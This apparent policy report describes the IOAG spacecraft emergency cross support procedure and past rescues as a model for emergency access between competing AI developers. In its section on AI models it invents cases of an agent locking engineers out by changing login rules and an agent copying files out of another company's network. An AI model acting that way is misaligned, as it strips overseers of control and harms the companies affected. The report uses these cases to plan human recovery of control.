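# Spacecraft emergency cross support as a model for emergency access between competing AI developers

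## What does it mean to lose a spacecraft, or to lose control of an AI model?

In spacecraft emergency cross support, one space agency helps another that is about to lose a spacecraft. The helping agency points its antennas at the craft and carries the radio link, while the agency that operates the craft still decides what to send. Ideally the two have settled the contacts, data formats and tests beforehand, because an emergency leaves little time for them. Competing companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models could in principle make a similar agreement now about what access each would give another if a model went badly wrong. How much they can learn from the space arrangement depends on what an operator loses in each case and what an outsider could provide to help recover it.

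The operator of a lost spacecraft has lost radio contact with it, but the craft is often still in its orbit and may be largely intact. The European Space Agency's *Telemetry & Telecommand* explains that all data enters or leaves a spacecraft through its radio units, so without them nobody on the ground can learn what is wrong or send a correction. In November 2026 the American company Starfish Space lost contact with Otter 24C, its first craft for servicing other satellites. Wall (2026), in *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft*, reported that Starfish, NASA and Astro Digital had concluded that they could not recover it.

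The loss can also be partial. On November 14, 2026, NASA still picked up the carrier signal of its Voyager 1 probe, the plain radio tone onto which a spacecraft encodes its data, but received no data. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) adds that a similar fault in November 2023 was in an onboard computer, and that engineers had restored normal science operations by June 2024. A command now takes a day to reach Voyager 1, and the answer takes another day to come back. Its engineers can wait that long, but the operator of a tumbling satellite with a draining battery has to act sooner.

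### How people run a spacecraft

In this report, the owner is the agency that operates the spacecraft, and the helper is the agency that lends its ground stations. The owner's staff write the spacecraft's commands and monitor its condition from a control centre. In the typical small mission described in NASA's guide to ground systems, all communication with the spacecraft goes through this centre, and scientists must send their requests there. The antennas are elsewhere, at ground stations that may be on another continent. Each station has a dish, a transmitter, a receiver and a data line to the control centre.

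Telemetry is the data that the spacecraft sends down, such as temperatures, computer states and camera images. Telecommand is the digital instructions sent up to the craft, which it either carries out or loads as new software. The station also tracks the craft by measuring the radio signal itself. According to NASA's *Deep Space Network*, the shift in the signal's frequency gives the craft's speed along the line of sight to a fraction of a millimetre per second, and tones that the craft receives and sends back give its distance to about a metre. Navigators work out the trajectory from these figures and use it to predict where the dish should point next time.

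Anyone with a recent prediction of the spacecraft's position can aim a dish at it, including an agency that has never dealt with it before. If the prediction is slightly off, the station sweeps its antenna around the expected position until it picks up the signal, which it can then follow automatically. Finding the spacecraft is harder when nobody is sure which object is which. NASA warns that after a launch that releases several satellites close together, the public tracking catalogue may need more than a week to list them, and that it is not unusual for operators to spend weeks trying to contact one catalogued object after another until their satellite responds.

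A station can reach only what is above its horizon. A satellite in low orbit crosses the sky fast. Merlin, in *KSATlite 10 years*, puts a typical contact at about eight minutes for the antennas of the Norwegian company KSAT. The satellite is then out of reach until it comes over another station. (Relay satellites in higher orbits can fill the gaps, usually at lower data rates.) A distant probe hardly moves against the sky, but it rises and sets at each station as the Earth turns. NASA therefore keeps its deep-space antennas at three sites, in California, Spain and Australia, about 120 degrees of longitude apart. NASA's *Telecom* describes a handover from California to Australia. As the probe nears the horizon in California, the Australian station switches on a transmitter tuned so that the probe receives the same frequency as before, and two seconds later the Californian station switches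 off its transmitter.

### Cross support, the IOAG and the CCSDS

Few agencies have antennas all round the world. India's space agency, ISRO, has a 32-metre dish for distant spacecraft on its own territory, and sometimes needs to command a craft that is out of the dish's view. Building more such stations abroad is very expensive, as ESA points out, so ISRO borrows time on other agencies' stations. Using one agency's ground stations and networks to serve another agency's spacecraft is called cross support, and most of it is routine. ESA trades station time with the Italian, French, German, Japanese and American agencies, which track ESA's own missions in return, according to *Estrack*, ESA's account of its station network.

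Even routine support takes preparation. ESA and ISRO signed their agreement in June 2021. By that December they had tested whether their radio equipment worked together for ISRO's solar observatory Aditya-L1, then due for launch in 2022. ISRO's navigators also tested their orbit software on ESA's Gaia spacecraft, and ESA's specialists compared the results with their own measurements. Under the plan in ESA (2022), whichever station had the craft in view would send telemetry to ESA's control centre in Darmstadt, which would forward it to ISRO for analysis.

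Agencies coordinate such work through the Interagency Operations Advisory Group (IOAG), which senior managers from the agencies founded in Paris in June 1999. IOAG's *Procedures Manual* (2013) distinguishes interoperability from cross support. Interoperability is the technical ability of two systems to exchange information and use what they receive. Cross support is an agreement to use that ability. Agencies can have one without the other, and presumably so can AI developers.

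IOAG's *Roles and Responsibilities* lists eight members: ESA and the national agencies of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies of Australia, China, India, Russia, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates are observers. The Chinese and Russian agencies therefore belong to the same forum as NASA, though without a vote. Full members undertake to request and provide cross support in line with the group's recommendations, but observers do not have to. Members are not required to build anything they have no use for themselves. These duties are modest, which may partly explain why so many agencies could accept them.

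The IOAG does not write technical standards itself but passes its needs to other bodies, chiefly the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), which the major space agencies formed in 1982. CCSDS has 11 member agencies, 33 observer agencies and 141 industrial associates. Members must make their best efforts to align their internal standards with the committee's.

A spacecraft that follows the standards puts its telemetry measurements in packets, each labelled with its contents and size, and loads the packets into frames. A known pattern of bits marks the start of each frame. A suitably equipped station of any agency can use that pattern to split the stream into frames and forward them without knowing what the measurements mean. The owner's control centre interprets the data. NASA's *Data Standards* argues that common standards of this kind let agencies support each other and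 so avoid building their own stations. The standards do not settle frequencies or radio licences, which still have to match.

For a long time, spacecraft emergencies had no standing process of their own. Tai, Soula, Shigeta and colleagues (2016), in *The IOAG Recommendations on Spacecraft Emergency Cross Support*, recount that the IOAG set up a team in 2014 to create the first one. They reasoned that an emergency is unplanned and needs a fast response, which was harder to give without a standard process between the agency asking for help and the agency answering.

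### How companies run an AI model

A current large AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that training has adjusted until the model produces useful output. After training, the weights are a set of files that may be enormous but can be copied like any others. Unlike with a spacecraft, anyone who has a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

A deployed model runs for users outside the team that trained it. To deploy it, the developer loads the weights onto inference servers, which are machines with specialised chips. A server takes in text, computes how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. A popular model runs as many identical copies in several data centres, so two questions from the same person may go to different copies. The servers often belong to a cloud host, a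 company that rents out computing. Amazon's cloud business rents servers to AI developers and also rents ground antennas to satellite operators by the minute.

Other companies' software reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests and replies. Each request carries a key that identifies the customer's account, and the developer can record the requests, filter them, limit their number or cancel the key. For example, an airline might build a booking assistant that sends the model each passenger's question through the API, together with the airline's standing instructions. The passenger, who is the end user, may not know whose model is answering. The developer sees the airline's account and the text of the request, but usually not who the passenger is.

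An agent, which is a model combined with a program that lets it act through tools, lengthens the chain. The model's output may contain a request to run a command, open a web page or send a message. The program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. This can go on for hours without a person reading along. The program often runs on the airline's or the passenger's machines, with passwords that one of them supplied. At least four parties can then interrupt the agent, though each sees only part of what it is doing. The developer can cancel the key, the cloud host can cut off the servers, the business can stop the program, and the user can withdraw the passwords.

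"Losing control" of a model can mean several things. The developer may be unable to stop the model on the developer's own servers because an intruder, or the model itself running as an agent, has changed the access rules. The servers may instead respond normally, but nobody knows which of many thousands of accounts is causing the harm. Or a copy of the weights may be running on a stranger's machines, where the developer cannot shut it down. This is normal for open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download. It becomes an emergency only when someone has stolen weights the developer meant to keep private or is doing serious damage with published ones.

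The owners in these two emergencies also usually want opposite outcomes. A spacecraft in trouble often stops transmitting, and its owner wants to get it working again. A model out of control would probably keep producing output, and its developer would usually want to shut it down. Shutdown would disrupt service for customers, but it is a remedy for the developer, whereas the permanent silence of a spacecraft is what the space agency is trying to prevent.

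### Three kinds of emergency access

Emergency access is access that the parties agree on in advance and open only in an emergency. Between AI developers, it could take three forms. The invented examples below show how they differ.

One form of emergency access is helping a developer regain control of its own model. For example, developer A might use its model as an agent to maintain its servers. Following a badly worded instruction, the agent replaces the login rules and locks out A's engineers. They cannot trust the reports from A's monitoring software either, because it runs on the same servers. A asks its competitor B for clean servers and a few engineers. A's staff use B's servers to examine copies of the logs and arrange with the cloud host to end the runaway jobs.

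A developer may also need help to stop someone else's model. Suppose B notices one night that an agent is copying files out of B's network. The traffic suggests that the agent runs on A's model, through an account that A sold to a third company. B can block the agent on its own network, but it cannot cancel the account. For that, it needs someone at A who answers the phone at three in the morning, believes the report and has the authority to act on it.

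In the remaining form of emergency access, one developer uses another's model to respond to an emergency. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in software that A and B both rely on. A has suspended its best model because it suspects the attackers have tampered with it. B has an unreleased model that is very good at repairing code, and A asks to use it for two days.

Of these cases, helping a company regain control of its own model is the closest to spacecraft emergency cross support. The owner asks for help, the helper lends equipment and people, and the owner keeps making the decisions. When B wants A's model stopped, the request does not come from the owner. The equivalent in space would be one agency pressing another to silence a satellite that was jamming its signals, which is more a dispute than a rescue. When A borrows B's model, B lends what the two companies compete to build, whereas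 an agency that lends an hour on a dish gives away nothing comparable.

Even the closest case is only a partial match. The owner of a lost spacecraft lacks an antenna in the right place, at the right time, with enough power to reach it. A developer can normally reach its servers over the internet from anywhere, and if it can't, a competitor's internet connection is unlikely to do better. B would more likely contribute machines unaffected by the fault and people who understand such systems. A could buy some of that from a cloud host or a security firm, so B would have to offer something they don't.

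## How does the emergency cross support procedure work?

In 2014 the IOAG set up the Spacecraft Emergency Cross Support Working Group, which wrote a standard operating procedure for an agency that needs another agency's ground stations to save a spacecraft. Its members came from ESA and the space agencies of France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the United States. In *Note on Emergency Support Services*, Harrison (2014) forwarded a message in which Michael Schmidt of ESA asked the IOAG's delegates whether helpers should commit to a response time, how long their help should last, and what agencies could do for each other without a signed agreement. Schmidt saw no need for special equipment because the agencies already maintained their ordinary stations, and the finished version relies on those stations. The procedure consists of definitions, lists of stations and contacts, and the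 steps to take.

"An International Standard Procedure for Managing Spacecraft Emergency Cross Support" describes the procedure and is the first paper in *Space Operations Beyond Boundaries to Human Endeavours* (Cruzen, Schmidhuber and Lee, 2022), a volume of conference papers. The conference programme, the International Astronautical Federation's *Standardized Ground Segment Services for Spacecraft Operations* (2020), lists John Reynolds of ESA as the speaker for the paper of that title. The working group planned a second issue of the procedure, which would add a 32-metre antenna at Goonhilly in Cornwall to the list of stations. It is unclear whether that issue has come out. *Report from Interagency Operations Advisory Group (IOAG) to ICG* (Parker and Enderle, 2023) still listed the group among the IOAG's working groups.

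### What counts as an emergency

Under the procedure, a spacecraft is in an emergency when it is in an abnormal state and will be destroyed or lose essential systems if that state persists. The payload, meaning the cameras or instruments the craft exists to carry, does not count as essential. A crewed mission is also in an emergency when any condition inside or outside the craft could harm the crew's health or safety, even if the craft would survive.

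A failure on the ground does not count as an emergency by itself, and neither does the loss of scientific data. An agency whose only dish breaks down while its satellite is healthy has to arrange routine cross support or wait for the repair. If the broken dish kept the agency from correcting a fault on board, the satellite's condition would presumably qualify. These exclusions probably protect the agencies that help, which may have to take an antenna away from their own missions. A comparable rule for AI developers would exclude ordinary outages, in which a model is unavailable but does no harm.

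Suppose a satellite called Petrel photographs farmland from a low orbit. Its owner has one ground station, which can contact it on a few passes each morning and evening. One evening, Petrel fires its thrusters to raise its orbit while it is out of the station's view. When it passes over at 21:10, the station receives a few seconds of telemetry before the signal breaks off. The thrusters cut out early, Petrel is tumbling, and its solar panels mostly miss the Sun. The battery will last about fourteen hours. At 22:45 the station receives no signal, and Petrel will not pass over again for ten hours.

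The missing photographs would not entitle the owner to emergency help, but the draining battery does.

### Three levels of preparation

How quickly another agency can help depends mostly on what the two agencies did beforehand. The procedure has three levels of support.

| | Committed | Acknowledged | Non-registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before the emergency | The helper guarantees working services from chosen stations | The helper agrees that it could lend chosen stations | None |
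| Station settings | Ready and tested | Often untested | Staff enter them after the request |
| Later tests | Periodic | None | None |
| Data line to the control centre | Permanent | A plan for setting one up quickly | The two sides improvise one |
| What the owner can expect | Telemetry and command once the station has contact | At least a search and a diagnosis of the signal | Best efforts, after a much longer wait |

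Committed support costs the most. The spacecraft's owner pays for a permanent data line, and both agencies spend staff time on tests for an emergency that may never happen. In return, the owner can expect telemetry as soon as the station has found the spacecraft. ESA has arranged this kind of support from NASA's 70-metre antennas for its Solar Orbiter probe.

Acknowledged support is cheaper, and the agencies can negotiate how much readiness they want to pay for. For example, they might settle the radio licences in advance but leave the data line until somebody needs it. Without any registration, the agencies have to do all this work after the spacecraft is already in trouble, and Petrel's battery might run out before they finish. In one exercise, ESA staff concluded that entering the settings for an unfamiliar spacecraft would typically take at least one person-day.

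*The IOAG Recommendations on Spacecraft Emergency Cross Support* measures response time from when the helper accepts a request to when its station is ready. This excludes the time the owner takes to notice the fault and find the right person to ask, and the time the helper takes to agree, so the total delay is longer than the response time. Good contacts can shorten the delay before the helper accepts, and tests can shorten the response time itself.

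The working group wrote the procedure mainly for mission managers who are nearing launch and still choosing stations for their spacecraft. Teams already flying a mission can also use it to make up for a weakness they have discovered, and teams in an emergency can use it to look for help. All of them follow the same steps: find a possible helper, check that it can do the job, prepare the station, support the passes and end the support. An owner with committed or acknowledged support has finished most of the first three steps before an emergency.

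Petrel was a cheap mission, so its owner chose acknowledged support from a larger agency. The two agencies agreed on the stations and the radio licences, and planned a virtual private network (an encrypted internet connection) that their engineers could set up within a few hours.

### Choosing a station and a person to call

The procedure includes a list of assets that gives the location, usual kind of mission and radio bands of each ground station that member agencies may make available in an emergency. The kind of mission matters because a large dish built to follow a slow, distant probe may not suit a satellite that crosses the sky in minutes. The bands also differ with distance, and those for deep space apply beyond two million kilometres from Earth.

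Two further figures describe the radio link. The figure of merit indicates how faint a signal the station can pick up, and the effective radiated power indicates how strong a signal it can send towards the spacecraft. The list also shows which countries refuse to transmit without a licence, even when a spacecraft is about to be lost.

The helper needs equivalent information about the spacecraft. The procedure includes a template that lists what the owner has to supply, and the owner can copy most of it from the technical document that defines the mission's radio link. Petrel's manager filled in the template before launch. The manager also picked two of the helper's stations, one in the far north, which Petrel passes on nearly every orbit, and one in the southern hemisphere.

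Each participating agency names two points of contact. The spacecraft's owner first approaches the initial point of contact, usually a manager, whatever the level of support. This person handles the legal and administrative steps, oversees the technical preparations and tells the owner how to reach the operational point of contact, who deals with the owner in real time during the emergency. The people running the antennas therefore do not have to decide whether their agency should help.

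### Declaring the emergency

When Petrel fails to appear at 22:45, the engineers on shift cannot declare a spacecraft emergency, because normally only the mission operations manager can do that. The rule causes a delay if the manager is asleep, but it makes a helper less likely to clear an antenna for a false alarm. The engineers wake Petrel's manager, who reads the last telemetry and declares an emergency at 23:00.

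The manager calls the helper's initial point of contact and then the operational one. The second call starts the helper's internal process, in which staff authenticate the declaration, commit people and equipment, prepare the station and limit disruption to their own missions. Authentication matters because a false declaration could trick an agency into pointing a transmitter at somebody else's satellite. Each agency checks requests by its own rules, and there is no common method. An obvious check would be to call the owner's control centre back on a number already on file.

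The helper then has to find time on the antenna. Petrel will pass over the northern station at 01:20, but the station is already booked for another satellite. The helper's schedulers move that contact to a later orbit and send Petrel's owner a list of the passes they can offer. Agencies arrange routine contacts through service management, the exchange of requests, settings and schedules between an owner and a station. The emergency system that the working group recommended also includes service management. CCSDS's *Cross Support Service Management* (2026) is a draft of best practices for it.

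Shortly before the pass, the owner briefs everyone by voice. Petrel's flight controllers explain that they first want to know whether the transmitter is on, and that they don't plan to send commands yet. They also confirm that the station has the latest orbit data, because a station working from an old file can search the wrong part of the sky for the whole pass.

### Finding the satellite

The helper can provide four groups of services: flight dynamics, engineering, standard telemetry and command, and network services. Petrel's owner needs all of them, beginning with flight dynamics, which means calculating where a spacecraft is and where it will go.

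With committed or acknowledged support, the two agencies should already have a working way to exchange trajectories. The helper's specialists turn the owner's data into pointing predictions, which the antenna uses to track the spacecraft. An owner without such an arrangement has to send its latest or expected trajectory in a standard format, the CCSDS Orbit Data Message. After the tracking, the station sends the owner its measurements of the signal. The owner normally calculates the new orbit from them, though it can ask the helper to do so.

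The prediction for Petrel is wrong because the thrusters cut out early. Petrel is in a lower and slightly faster orbit than planned, and by 01:20 it is five seconds ahead of schedule. At about 7.5 kilometres per second, that puts it about 37 kilometres from its predicted position. From 1,000 kilometres away, the error is about two degrees.

A 13-metre dish pointed two degrees away from Petrel would miss it. The width of an antenna's beam in degrees is roughly 70 times the wavelength divided by the diameter of the dish. Petrel transmits at a wavelength of 14 centimetres, so the dish's beam is about 0.75 degrees wide. A dish with a tenth of the diameter would have a beam of 7.5 degrees, wide enough to include Petrel, but would collect only a hundredth of the power. That might be enough for a satellite in low orbit, but the signal from a probe near Mars would be far too faint.

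Such searches are part of the engineering services, which cover cases where the craft or its trajectory is abnormal. The station can use a smaller antenna, sweep the dish around the expected position, or follow the predicted path a few seconds early or late. If the error in the predicted path could be larger, flight dynamics specialists can calculate several trajectories, such as those that would result if the thrusters had performed much better or worse than planned, and the station can try each in turn.

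The station helping Petrel points its dish along the predicted path two seconds early, then four seconds early, and picks up a signal. The owner now knows the transmitter is on. While the dish follows the signal, the station records the dish's angles and the shift in the signal's frequency. By the end of the pass, the owner has enough measurements to improve the orbit prediction.

### Diagnosing a bad signal

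The station still cannot extract usable telemetry from Petrel's signal. Engineering services also cover this situation, using methods that don't require the satellite to cooperate.

The station can display the signal's spectrum, which shows its frequency, its noise and whether it carries data. It can also plot the signal's strength over time. Petrel's signal strengthens and weakens every forty seconds, which suggests that the satellite is rotating, turning its antenna towards the Earth and away again. To read a signal, a receiver must lock on to the carrier tone, then find the timing of the individual symbols, then recognise complete frames. The station can report which of these steps fails, which gives the owner a clue to the fault.

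Petrel's carrier is steady enough for the station to follow, but good frames arrive only in short bursts when the signal is strongest. The station also makes an open-loop recording, a digital copy of the radio signal before the receiver tries to interpret it. Specialists may be able to recover some of the telemetry from it later.

After studying the bursts, the owner wants to transmit to Petrel on the next pass, at 02:55. Receiving a signal first makes this much easier because it proves that the spacecraft is still operating and is roughly where the antenna is pointing. The station can still transmit to a silent spacecraft, but it is much less likely to succeed.

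The receiver on a damaged or unusually cold spacecraft may no longer be tuned to exactly its normal frequency. A station therefore sweeps its transmission across a range of frequencies until the receiver locks on. In an emergency, the station can widen the range, sweep more slowly or keep sweeping. It can also lengthen the bit pattern sent before each command, which gives the receiver more time to synchronize.

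If nobody knows the trajectory well enough to aim even the transmitter, the station can transmit through a small horn antenna attached to the dish. The signal then covers much more of the sky but is far weaker. Stations use this method mainly for satellites in low orbit, often after a launcher has released one in the wrong place.

### Who sends the commands

Standard services are those that agencies use in routine cross support. To deliver telemetry, the station must be able to receive and decode the signal correctly. It also needs a link to the control centre that uses Space Link Extension, a set of CCSDS protocols for sending spacecraft data between stations and control centres. To deliver commands, the station needs the same link. Normally, it must also already be decoding telemetry, and the spacecraft must be receiving and carrying out commands properly.

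The standard services also include measurements of speed and distance. What a station can measure depends on the spacecraft's radio. If only the downlink works, the station can measure the shift in the frequency it receives. If the spacecraft is in coherent mode, in which it derives its transmitting frequency from the signal it receives, the station can measure the shift more precisely over the round trip. Measuring distance also requires compatible equipment on board. The procedure excludes one advanced technique that compares a spacecraft's signal at widely separated stations.

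Spacecraft that do not follow CCSDS standards may get only engineering services. A station might be able to find such a craft and describe its signal, but not pass on its telemetry in a form the control centre can use.

Network services connect the station to the control centre. Petrel's two agencies start setting up their planned private network at midnight, and it works by 02:30. If it had failed, they could have routed the data through a third organisation already linked to both. Agencies with no plan might rent a connection from a commercial cloud company, though that could raise security problems.

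At 02:55 the station finds Petrel quickly with the corrected prediction, and the frames now go straight to the owner. The flight controllers read the battery's charge and the satellite's rotation. They choose a command to slow the tumbling, encode it and send it to the station as a finished block of data. The station puts the block on its carrier and transmits it. The control centre confirms what it has sent and looks for the command's effect in the next telemetry.

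The helper provides the radio link to Petrel, but the owner still decides which commands to send. The helper's staff do not need to know what the commands do or whether they are the right ones. They do control their own equipment, so they can refuse a pass, give it to another mission or keep the transmitter off.

The two sides have to keep talking during the pass. The controllers report whether the frames are good, how the satellite is doing and which of its radios is working. They also warn the station before any step that could interrupt the signal or change its frequency or data rate. For example, a few seconds of silence are expected when Petrel switches to its spare transmitter, and without a warning the station's staff might think they had lost it and start searching again.

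This division would appeal to AI developers because the helper could assist without learning how to operate the owner's model. It works for spacecraft because the station handles only the signal, and the owner's knowledge of the craft stays in the control centre. A developer that lent servers to run a competitor's model would have the model's weights on its own machines, so it would need another way to maintain the division.

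### Transmitting without the control centre

The hardest case for this division is a service called local radiation. If a spacecraft is in imminent danger and the station has no link to the control centre, the owner can ask the helper, presumably by telephone, to transmit anyway.

If Petrel's private network had failed just before the 02:55 pass, the station could still have transmitted a signal that swept up and down in frequency and watched the frequency that came back. If Petrel was in coherent mode and its receiver had locked on, the frequency of its own signal would have risen and fallen with the sweep. The helper could then have told the owner that the receiver worked, ruling out one serious fault before the network was restored.

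For those few minutes, the helper's staff would work without the owner's live supervision. They would still be doing what the owner had asked, and this kind of test does not require them to write a command or choose how to save the satellite. In principle, a station could also transmit a command that the owner had encoded earlier and sent as a file. The helper would then have some control over when the command was transmitted, but not over its content.

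Local radiation differs from commanding in the blind, in which the control centre has its data line and sends commands through the station but receives nothing from the spacecraft, so the owner can direct the operation without seeing the result. In local radiation, the station may receive the spacecraft's signal clearly even though none of it reaches the control centre.

An AI developer that lost access to its own control systems could ask for something similar. A helper might test whether the systems still responded to outside requests and report back by phone. The helper would not need credentials that allowed it to change the systems.

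### Ending the support

Petrel's rotation slows after the second command, and by the pass at 04:30 the solar panels are charging the battery. The owner keeps using the northern station through the morning because one good pass does not prove the satellite is safe. By evening, Petrel has responded normally on several passes over the owner's own station.

The owner then declares that the emergency is over and the mission has recovered. It sends the helper a debriefing message describing what went wrong and how well the recovery worked. The helper writes its own report on the stations and services it used, with figures from its scheduling and statistics systems. For Petrel, the owner would report that the orbit prediction was five seconds off, and the helper would report which search found the satellite and how long the private network took to set up. The two agencies could use those details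 to decide whether Petrel should move up to committed support.

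## Has it worked, and what do law, licences and money allow?

Petrel is an invented satellite, and there appears to be no published case of an agency using the finished procedure to save a real one. The working group tested the three levels of preparation on healthy spacecraft. Agencies have helped each other in real emergencies, but the best-known cases happened before the procedure existed.

### Three trials

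ESA's standing arrangement with NASA for Solar Orbiter, which launched in February 2020 to study the Sun, is an example of committed support. ESA normally runs the mission through its own 35-metre dishes in Spain, Australia and Argentina. In an emergency, NASA would provide larger dishes with high-power transmitters. The agencies have set up the data and voice lines, station settings, radio licences and scheduling, and planned regular tests.

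The arrangement shows that two agencies are willing to pay for committed support and keep it ready, but it is weaker evidence of how they would perform in an emergency. In its first four years, Solar Orbiter never needed its worst-case recovery, in which the craft spins while stations listen for a beacon from its backup antenna. ESA's *Solar Orbiter prepared for worst case scenario* describes how controllers then rehearsed this recovery in flight. They loaded commands to return the craft to normal if they heard nothing, set it spinning, and detected the beacon.

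The French agency CNES and the Japanese agency JAXA tried acknowledged support under their existing agreement to track each other's spacecraft. CNES pretended to have lost a satellite and sent JAXA orbit data with a deliberate timing error, so the satellite would cross the sky earlier or later than predicted. JAXA set up its stations at short notice. On the first pass its antenna scanned the sky in a fixed pattern, and on the second it followed the predicted path, shifted in time. JAXA then sent CNES a display of the signal's spectrum and a plot of its strength so that CNES could check it was the right signal.

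The satellite was transmitting normally throughout, which made it easier to find than a tumbling one like Petrel.

For non-registered support, ESA had its Cebreros station in Spain listen for Hayabusa2, a Japanese asteroid probe. Cebreros had no settings for the probe, so engineers took one of the identities that ESA's stations keep for tests and filled in Hayabusa2's frequencies, expected frequency shifts and decoder settings, a job that takes at least one person-day. The station found the signal at 512 symbols per second, but it was barely strong enough to read. Many frames were corrupt, though the Japanese control centre could have used some of them. Cebreros had no data line to that centre, so it stored the frames, and ESA staff later copied them to Darmstadt but did not send them on to Japan.

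Cebreros never switched on its transmitter, because it had no licence to transmit to Hayabusa2 and there was no emergency. The test also did not start from scratch, because ESA already had orbit predictions for the probe at its station in Argentina and only had to convert them.

Neither the French and Japanese exercise nor the one at Cebreros included a command, so they do not show that a helper with little preparation could restore an owner's control of its spacecraft. All the agencies involved had members on the working group, so their engineers presumably knew whom to call. An unfamiliar owner would have to convince the helper that its request was genuine, and the helper might have to take an antenna away from a working mission.

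### Rescues before the procedure existed

The closest precedent is the rescue of XMM-Newton, ESA's X-ray observatory, in October 2008. On Saturday 18 October, the spacecraft passed out of view of a ground station in Chile as planned. A timed command should then have switched it to the antenna on its other side, but an hour later the next station, at Villafranca in Spain, received no signal.

Kirsch (2009), in *XMM recoveries in 2008 and the new operations strategy re. antennae switching*, lists the explanations the controllers ruled out. They found no fault at Villafranca, and the station in Chile could not find the signal either. The orbit data was consistent. Sending a blind command to turn on the spare transmitter made no difference. The remaining possible cause was the switch that connects the transmitters to the antennas.

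On Monday, amateur astronomers in Germany took photographs that showed XMM-Newton intact. Radar and telescope measurements showed that its orbit matched the prediction to within a kilometre. On Tuesday, ESA's 35-metre dish at New Norcia in Australia picked up a signal 55 decibels, or about 300,000 times, too weak, which suggested that the switch had stuck between its two positions.

New Norcia could receive the craft's signal but could not command it. Its commands were still too weak by about 8 decibels, a factor of six, according to ESA's *XMM-Newton News #83* (2008). ESA declared a spacecraft emergency and asked NASA for a dish at Goldstone in California. The 34-metre dish was no bigger than ESA's own, but it had a powerful transmitter and a view of XMM-Newton when the craft was closest to Earth. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so a craft two and a half times closer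 receives about six times as much power.

NASA's Canberra station could not be used because it did not support the frequency. Staff had to configure Goldstone on Wednesday to work with XMM-Newton, and ESA's team checked the plan on a simulator. ESA's controllers then sent the command through Goldstone, the switch moved back to its last working position, and Villafranca regained contact at about six that evening. Kirsch notes that by Friday the craft's angle to the Sun would have exceeded its limit and triggered an emergency mode. That would have disturbed the orbit and made it harder to send commands in the blind.

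Six years before anyone started to write the procedure, ESA and NASA did most of what it now describes. Years of routine cooperation probably made this possible. A committed arrangement would still have saved time, because tests would have shown beforehand that Canberra could not be used and that Goldstone needed new settings.

Phobos-Grunt, a Russian mission to Mars, shows how much slower emergency support can be. It reached low Earth orbit on 8 November 2011, but its engine failed to fire for the journey to Mars and Russia lost contact. NPO Lavochkin, the company operating the craft for the Russian space agency, asked ESA for help. ESA tried to contact the craft almost every day from 9 November without success, partly because nobody knew its orbit accurately enough to aim a large dish (ESA, 2011).

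ESA then attached a small horn antenna to its 15-metre dish at Perth, Australia. It kept the power low partly because Phobos-Grunt's receiver was built for the faint signals of deep space. On 22 November the station sent commands that Lavochkin had supplied, and the craft switched on its transmitter. The procedure now includes this horn technique, perhaps because of this experience.

The next night, with better orbit data and a much stronger signal, ESA received telemetry and forwarded it to the Russian controllers. According to ESA (2011), the craft answered only while one of its two antennas faced Perth. On the night of 24 November, Perth used the settings that had worked before to send a full set of Russian commands during four passes, but ESA (2011) reported no reply. The mission was lost even though ESA had done its part, and Phobos-Grunt fell back into the atmosphere in January 2012.

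It is unclear how much the two sides had arranged before the launch. ESA's reports mention a service manager for Phobos-Grunt, so there may have been some earlier contact, but the rescue was largely improvised.

### When the helper has the expertise

On 25 June 1998, controllers lost contact with SOHO, a solar observatory that ESA had procured and NASA was operating. According to Vandenbussche's *SOHO's Recovery*, the controllers did not realise that one gyroscope had stopped spinning, and then switched off a working one because they thought it was faulty. SOHO began to spin faster and lost power and telemetry.

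NASA had the antennas, but many of the engineers who knew SOHO best worked in Europe for ESA and the manufacturer, Matra Marconi Space. They wrote the first recovery procedure within a day, and the whole team was at NASA's Goddard centre by 28 June. A competing AI developer would not know the owner's model this well. SOHO was a joint mission, so ESA was also trying to save its own spacecraft.

Help also came from outside the two agencies. Alan Kiplinger, a researcher at the American weather and ocean agency NOAA, encouraged the radio observatory at Arecibo in Puerto Rico to join the search, according to ESA's *SOHO spacecraft located with ground based radar* (1998). On 23 July, Arecibo's 305-metre dish sent a 580-kilowatt signal towards SOHO, and NASA's 70-metre dish at Goldstone received the echo. The echo confirmed SOHO's position and showed that the spacecraft was rotating about once a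 minute.

NASA kept sending commands to SOHO for at least twelve hours a day, and ESA's stations in Australia, Spain and Belgium helped listen for a reply. On 3 August, after NASA transmitted from Canberra, SOHO replied in bursts of two to ten seconds. ESA's *SOHO spacecraft contacted* (1998) reports that ESA's Perth station also recorded them.

The bursts were too short to carry readable telemetry, and SOHO's batteries were nearly empty. The team had to repeat the command to charge one of them for ten hours before they received seven frames of telemetry. They then spent weeks thawing the fuel system before they could turn the solar panels back to the Sun on 16 September. SOHO returned to normal operation on 25 September, three months after it had gone silent. Agreeing to help in an emergency may therefore mean committing to much more than a few hours of antenna time.

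### Two spacecraft in 2026

ESA found its next lost spacecraft, the Proba-3 mission's Coronagraph, without using another space agency's antennas, as far as ESA's published accounts show. The Coronagraph photographs the Sun's faint outer atmosphere while a second satellite, flying in formation with it, blocks the Sun. In mid-February 2026, a fault turned the Coronagraph's solar panel away from the Sun and its battery drained. It stopped sending data and drifted away from its partner.

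ESA's *Where is Proba-3's Coronagraph* (2026) describes a search using ESA's own stations, two companies' telescopes, and the German radar that had tracked XMM-Newton. The satellite brightened and dimmed in a regular pattern, so it was probably spinning slowly. Engineers wanted to work out the spin and send commands just as the panel faced the Sun, when the receiver might briefly have enough power. By 19 March, Villafranca had received telemetry again, according to ESA's *Proba-3’s Coronagraph is alive!* (2026). SIDC's *ASPIICS is back in business!* reports that the pair flew in formation again after about two months of tests.

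NASA was less fortunate with MAVEN, which had studied the atmosphere of Mars from orbit for 11 years. In June 2026, after months of attempts to restore contact, its review board concluded that the craft was unrecoverable (Williams, 2026, *NASA Bids Farewell to MAVEN Mars Mission in Public Teleconference*). Another agency's antenna can help only if the craft can still receive or transmit. NASA also operates the large dishes that other agencies ask to borrow, so it probably had less to gain from cross support than most spacecraft owners would.

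### How the agencies settled the open questions

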